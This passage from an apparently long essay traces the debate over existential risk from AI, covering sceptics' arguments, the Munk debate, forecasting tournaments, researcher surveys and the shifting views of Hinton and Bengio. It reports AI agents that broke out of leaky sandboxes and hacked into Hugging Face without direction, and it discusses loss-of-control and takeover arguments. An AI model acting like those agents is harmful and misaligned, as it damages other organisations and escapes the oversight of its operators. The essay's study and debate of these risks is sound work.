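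LeCun also pointed out that almost all AI systems in 2019 were trained on an objective in advance and then ran without using it. This point deserved more discussion, because a theorem about a machine that calculates the best plan for its objective does not automatically apply to a network that has only learned behaviors from training. That is still a gap in Russell's argument. LeCun also said that nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world, but AI agents now do this routinely, if unreliably.

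Pinker also argued that advanced societies have a "culture of safety" that will deal with any serious risk. Russell replied that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things might fail. Pinker objected to some of the people doing this, even though his argument depended on such work.

### Too intelligent to be so stupid

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks a superintelligent machine would understand what people really wanted, and so would not ruin the world by following an instruction too literally. She also denies that intelligence is a separate quantity that engineers could increase without changing a machine's goals and common sense. Rodney Brooks similarly thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing.

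The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist does with his victims. Brooks's program might know that people object to its plan and give their objections no weight. Russell traces the point to David Hume, and Bostrom calls it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Russell observes that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17.

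This shows that a superintelligent machine with a destructive goal is possible. It does not show that anyone is likely to build one, and Mitchell's argument is better understood as a claim about likelihood. A machine that learns from an enormous amount of human writing may pick up human purposes along with knowledge. Today's language models give this some support, since they usually interpret requests as the user intended. How they behave when their training has rewarded something else remains an open question.

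The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it.

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, made a different and well-known argument in 2015. He wrote that people worry computers will get too smart and take over, but the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken over. There is a lot of truth in this. But one of Russell's examples of a machine with the wrong objective is a social-media algorithm that damages politics by maximizing clicks. Making that algorithm more intelligent would not be enough to fix the problem, because it would get better at maximizing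 clicks.

Russell complained that researchers had put their effort into "various forms of denial". He had heard colleagues argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He concluded that sceptics had failed to explain why superintelligent machines would *necessarily* remain under human control. That is a high standard, since nobody can prove that a bridge will necessarily stand, but engineers can at least calculate the load a bridge will bear. In 2019 no sceptic had a comparable calculation for a superintelligent machine.

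### The Munk debate

At a sold-out debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell argued against the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio, who had recently changed his mind about the danger, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

| Audience vote | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
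| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records the three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, but it was a weak one. Von Wendt (2023) noted in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so people voted later by email, and it is unclear how many did. A large majority still supported the motion.

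The two winners disagreed about much. According to von Wendt, who admits his account is heavily biased towards the other side, LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and thought people would keep it docile, while Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time and had no will of its own. LeCun thought the risk was about the same as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark took to be about one in 100 million. To put the risk that low, LeCun would have to be nearly certain that the safeguards will work, and his main reason was that nobody would be foolish enough to leave them out.

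### Safeguards in 2026

LeCun, who has since left Meta, has not changed his mind. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were leaky and horribly designed.

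He may well be right about the cause. But in 2019 he argued that people able to build very powerful machines would also be competent enough to install safeguards. OpenAI is one of the world's leading AI companies, and by his own account its safeguards were bad. An agent that carries out its task in a harmful way its makers failed to prevent is also very close to what Russell described.

Park Ji-eun (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes LeCun as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear. Aviation became very safe partly by learning from crashes, and LeCun himself pointed out in 2019 that early jetliners lost their wings. That way of learning works as long as people survive the early accidents and can still correct the design.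 In the same 2019 exchange, Bengio worried that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes become more damaging and leave less time to react.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved a planned model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. This partly supports LeCun's position, because the company found the fault and held the model back. But it also means that a leading developer had trained a frontier model that did not behave as it wanted.

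Neither event comes close to human extinction. A break-in at another company does not show that an AI could defeat every attempt to stop it, or that it would try to. But the events do undermine the assumption that safeguards will come as a matter of course, and the case for a negligible risk relied heavily on that assumption.

### Do present harms lose out?

Many AI ethics scholars object to prioritizing existential risk, whether or not they think superintelligence would be dangerous. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, the linguist Emily Bender and others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that companies are causing now, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and automating discrimination. They say it also flatters the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic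 Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said that people use vague talk of extinction as a "smokescreen".

These scholars were right that the harms were real and that industry had reasons to prefer a more distant subject. But their argument also depends on attention being roughly fixed, so that worry about extinction leaves less for everything else. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments on this, with more than 10,000 participants. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

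That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislatures and research funders, whose time and money are limited. Even with those limits, some measures serve both causes. An outside audit or a duty to report accidents is useful whether the model has discriminated against job applicants or broken out of its sandbox.

Bender (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. If so, it makes little sense to forecast what "AI" as a whole will do. But Bostrom defined superintelligence by what it can do, so his definition works even if "AI" is a bad name for the technology that achieves it. Refusing to discuss the subject also has a downside. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has largely declined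 to engage seriously with a technology that could affect billions of livelihoods.

AI enthusiasts make a version of the distraction argument, in which warnings about AI endanger its benefits. Mark Zuckerberg said that people arguing against AI were arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell replied that nobody calls nuclear safety engineers "against electricity", and that accidents such as Chernobyl did enormous damage to nuclear power. But the nuclear example also supports Zuckerberg's side, because public fear of nuclear power kept coal plants running, and their pollution kills people every year.

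### Numbers without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, made a more careful case against giving the risk priority. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from records of thousands of small ones and a good physical theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no such record or theory for extinction by AI, so any probability for it is a guess, and that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a guess that reasonable people can reject.

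Guesses about the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risk with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Williams and the institute describe. The median probability given for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

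A good track record would not tell us whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better. They suggest that if we trust any of the estimates, we should trust the superforecasters'. That advice looks worse now that Todd has found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, though he did not score forecasts of extinction.

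The institute also found that the wording of the question can greatly change the answer. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. The institute later asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

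This result seriously undermines surveys of the public on extinction. But the respondents were neither AI experts nor superforecasters, and the institute had not tried the second format on either group. It also changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. AI researchers' answers have held up under milder changes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey says that researchers were randomly given different versions of the question, and every version produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent. One version added a time limit, which is a much gentler test than showing respondents a list of freak accidents.

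Governments still have to decide what to do. Suppose we count only eight billion lives, and some policy would cut the risk by a tenth.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 24 million |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 3 million |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | 2% | 16 million |
| College graduates, asked for odds | 1 in 30 million | 27 |

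The experts' and superforecasters' estimates differ by a factor of eight, but a cheap and effective policy is clearly worth having on either one. On the last figure, it would hardly be worth discussing. A government that does nothing is therefore acting as though the risk were very low or no policy would reduce it, whether or not it has estimated the risk. The tenth is an invented figure, and a bad policy could increase the risk.

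Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader fairly asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts about existential risk are so unreliable. Their better proposal is to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The reader wanted the policies to help if the risk is high as well. Research into controlling AI would help in both cases, so even this argument does not support the neglect of such research in earlier decades.

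### The missing quadrant

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They have since joined Rishi Bommasani in founding a research organisation on how society adapts to advanced AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan place themselves on a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

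Kapoor and colleagues think that many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take AI's potential seriously but not the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Both groups expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and they disagree about whether to welcome it. Other people take the bottlenecks seriously but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, if an AI discovers a drug in an afternoon, the clinical trials still take years.

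This is a good argument against assuming that superintelligence would change everything overnight. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI does not need a regulator's approval to break into a computer system. They propose a broad set of defences against that risk, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Their first results suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve to get early warning.

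## How opinion among AI researchers changed, and why it took so long

Hardly any sceptic in 2009 would have thought it worth testing AI for recursive self-improvement, as Kapoor and colleagues now do. Opinion began to change about five years after the AAAI panel, but it changed much more on some questions than on others.

### Bostrom's book and its reviewers

Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He argued that a machine much smarter than people could easily end up with goals nobody intended, that almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and resist interference, and that people might get only one chance to build it safely. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

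Stuart Russell praised the book, and some academics who disagreed published their reasons, which the AAAI panel had never done. John Searle argued in *The New York Review of Books* that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives of their own, so we need not fear that they will decide to kill us. Russell's coffee robot, which has no motives in that sense, is a counterexample.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote a more useful review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that greater intelligence brings almost unlimited power, and he thought Bostrom had exaggerated how hard it is to give a machine acceptable ethics. His proposal was to pick some admirable people who are now dead and tell the machine to do nothing that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. (A machine can't talk dead people round.)

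In 2014 no program could have understood that instruction. Companies now give language models roughly similar instructions in plain English, and the models usually follow them, so Davis deserves more credit than he got. But he didn't address how to make sure a machine follows the instruction when its training has rewarded something else.

### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Max Tegmark, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet the people who were worried about superintelligence. An open letter followed, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including Yann LeCun. Sceptics could sign it easily because the text did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Those topics appeared only in an attached list of research priorities, alongside unemployment and the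 law on driverless cars. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million. That summer it funded its first 37 projects, so academics could now get grants for this work.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about this time, Selman explained that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since he co-chaired the AAAI panel, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. For fifty years, researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that someone would describe the machine's surroundings to it. Selman said that even Stanley, the robot car that won a desert race in 2005, drove "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could use all those older methods.

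Selman also admitted that the field had not seen this coming. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on them before that much was available. This was a good reason to revise the claim about timing, but it had no bearing on the claim about danger, because the ability to see does not in itself make a machine harder to control.

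In his slides, he recalled the 2009 panel more favorably than its own report had described it. He said the general sentiment had been that AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, felt "too alarmist". In the interim report they published at the time, he and Horvitz wrote of scientists' "overall comfort".

Researchers who had become interested in safety needed problems they could work on. Yudkowsky's institute had a technical agenda, but it relied on logic and decision theory and seemed remote to most people in machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and others, was much closer to what they already did. It describes a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or cover up a mess so as not to see it. The first failure is the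 kind of side effect that Weld and Etzioni had tried to prevent in 1994, but *Concrete Problems* considers it in machines that learn. It also says that discussing such accidents doesn't require extreme scenarios, so a researcher could publish on safety without taking a position on superintelligence.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Attendees drew up a list of principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of attendees supported. Under three of these, AI that improves itself should be subject to strict safety measures, planning against existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact, and researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI because there is no consensus. These are close to the opposite of what the panel had reported, though people who accept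 an invitation to such a meeting aren't a random sample of the field.

Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher who attended, remembers a gulf between the academics and the futurists. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he recalls that a woman sat down beside him and, before saying anything else, asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen, and that his first thought was "Whoa, at least buy me a drink first!"

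### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, was worried about superintelligence long before 2023. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Asked why he did the research, he said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

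Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He gave two technical reasons in interviews that spring. First, thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and immediately share it with all the others, which people cannot do. Second, GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, seemed to contain far more knowledge than any person despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so its learning algorithm might be better than ours.

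The first reason is strong. The second is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than any person could read, and that same fact led Andrew Ng to conclude that human-level AI was far away. Hinton's dates also deserve some caution, given his forecast about radiologists. In December 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In August 2025 he suggested giving machines something like a maternal instinct, because the only case he knows of where the less intelligent party is in charge is a baby controlling its mother.

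Yoshua Bengio had taken Russell's side on some points in the 2019 argument with LeCun, but he had not made the risk his own concern. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI had seemed decades or even centuries away, and that he now thought it could come within two decades, perhaps within a few years. He changed his mind because he had used ChatGPT and seen how fast such systems were improving. He has since reorganised his career around the problem, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

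Hinton and Bengio changed their minds mainly because they came to expect superintelligence sooner. Neither reported finding a new argument that it would be dangerous. They had encountered the existing arguments years earlier but set them aside because such machines seemed so far off. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and was not persuaded.

### What people signed

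Two public statements in 2023 made the change visible. The first was a letter in March from the Future of Life Institute, which asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and eventually more than 30,000 others signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. The letter also raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs, so signing it does not show that someone feared extinction. Hinton did not sign because he was still at Google and did not want to criticise it in public.

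The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed in May with a one-sentence statement of the priority claim. The Center wrote that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, so they could all sign it and continue building AI.

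Laboratory staff have gone further since then. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Schulman, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing such research, but did not ask anyone to use them yet. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

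### What the surveys found

Famous people who change their minds get more attention than the thousands who never had a strong opinion. Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led surveys of researchers who publish at the top AI conferences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites some of the first results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports most of the later ones. The surveys define human-level AI strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

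| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 5% | Median 5%, mean 14% | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 15.7% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Chance that people's inability to control AI causes the same | Not asked | Median 10%, mean 20.5% | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
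| Chance that AI advances cause the same within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Year by which human-level AI has even odds | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The second row is surprising because the median researcher in Grace's survey already gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction in 2016, the year Etzioni announced that the experts saw no threat. That median has not changed since. Researchers' views on an intelligence explosion barely changed either. In all three surveys, the median respondent thought the argument for one had about an even chance of being broadly right. Nobody ran a comparable survey in 2009, so we can't tell whether the AAAI panel's views were typical of the field.

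Researchers changed their minds about priority mostly between 2016 and 2022, and about timing mostly in the year after ChatGPT came out. But they were slow to want to do the work themselves. In a 2016 survey, Grace's team gave researchers a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. About 39 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. By 2023 the share who rated it that important had risen to 54 per cent, but respondents still did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

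The probabilities are rough. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The third and fourth rows are inconsistent, because extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, though different people answered the two questions. About 15 per cent of those invited took part in 2023, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. But AI Impacts found that the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought.

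A rival survey seems to show the opposite. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 published AI researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4 per cent were about alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and prompting them to consider extinction.

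The two results are compatible because the questions differ. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and will almost certainly spread misinformation online can honestly name misinformation as their main worry, because it is far more likely.

A one-in-twenty chance that everybody dies ought to bother people more than an everyday problem does, but many respondents probably say 5 per cent only to mean that they can't rule it out. Similarly, some of Conitzer's colleagues tell him that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, and then seem to live their lives as before.

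Neither survey got answers from most of the people it was meant to cover. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, and AI Impacts puts it at 4 per cent. Both figures are right, because the higher one includes everyone who started the survey and the lower one includes only the 4,260 people whose answers went into the analysis.

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 and, in the title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, summed up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35 per cent preferred slower progress and 38 per cent preferred faster. The difference may not reflect a large change in opinion, because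 the 2023 question asked which speed would make people most optimistic and gave no option to stop. The majority Sandle reports is also weak evidence without knowing the size of the sample and how the pollsters chose it.

The views of academics and researchers at AI laboratories may now be diverging. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more doubtful than the laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Only nine of the 25 were academics, three of them professors, and the interviewers found some participants through a safety research programme.

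The gap probably exists both because laboratory staff see unreleased models and so have better evidence, and because people who expect explosive growth go to work where they think it will happen. Most of the interviewees expected companies to keep more of their best research models to themselves, so academics may find it harder to check that evidence.

### Why it took so long

The sceptics had careers to protect, and explanations like this affect how much their confidence should have counted as evidence. But explaining why people held a belief does not refute it. The sceptics' career interests do not show that they were wrong, just as Horvitz's comparison of the singularity to the Rapture did not show that Good was wrong.

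Conitzer blames the AI winters, the periods after the field had promised too much and lost its reputation and much of its funding. He says academics learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions about the future. His evidence is his own memory, but he was there, and his account fits what Horvitz and Selman wrote about slow progress. The winters can't explain everything, though, because the researchers Darrach consulted in 1970 were already neglecting safety before the first one. Also, a researcher who has learned not to speculate should say "I don't know" rather than claim that superhuman robots probably aren't possible.

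Science fiction made the subject embarrassing. One of O'Donovan's respondents wrote that they worried about how people use much stupider AI, not about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers in *2001* and *The Terminator*. Ng still calls the warnings science fiction. These remarks show that researchers associate the subject with science fiction, but not that the association caused anyone's opinion, since a person who already thinks an idea is silly will pick a silly example.

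Survey evidence suggests that many researchers were unfamiliar with the arguments. Field asked 111 people, mostly academic researchers, about several concepts from safety research. About 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such concepts. But this is a correlation in a small sample with a 10 per cent response rate, and the causation may run the other way, because people don't read up on what they have already dismissed. People can also follow the story of the coffee robot without knowing the jargon. In Grace's survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everybody else, which suggests that ignorance alone does not produce confident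 dismissal.

Financial incentives explain less of the delay than people tend to assume. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits a financial motive. But the laboratory researchers in Field's interviews took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did, and over a thousand company employees have signed a warning about it. University professors had less money at stake and were still slower to worry, so money can't be the main reason for their delay.

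Bengio's explanation is more personal. In essays since 2023 he has written that AI researchers find it hard to accept the danger because doing so means questioning the value of their own work, and that he had wanted to feel good about his. This is one man's introspection, offered after he had changed his mind and had an earlier view to explain. Still, it is an uncomfortable thing for a scientist to admit, which makes it more credible, and Hinton's 2015 remark about discovery being too sweet, made while he was still doing the work, gives it some support. People who have spent twenty years warning about superintelligence can be under the same pressure, since they would also find it painful to learn that they had been wrong.
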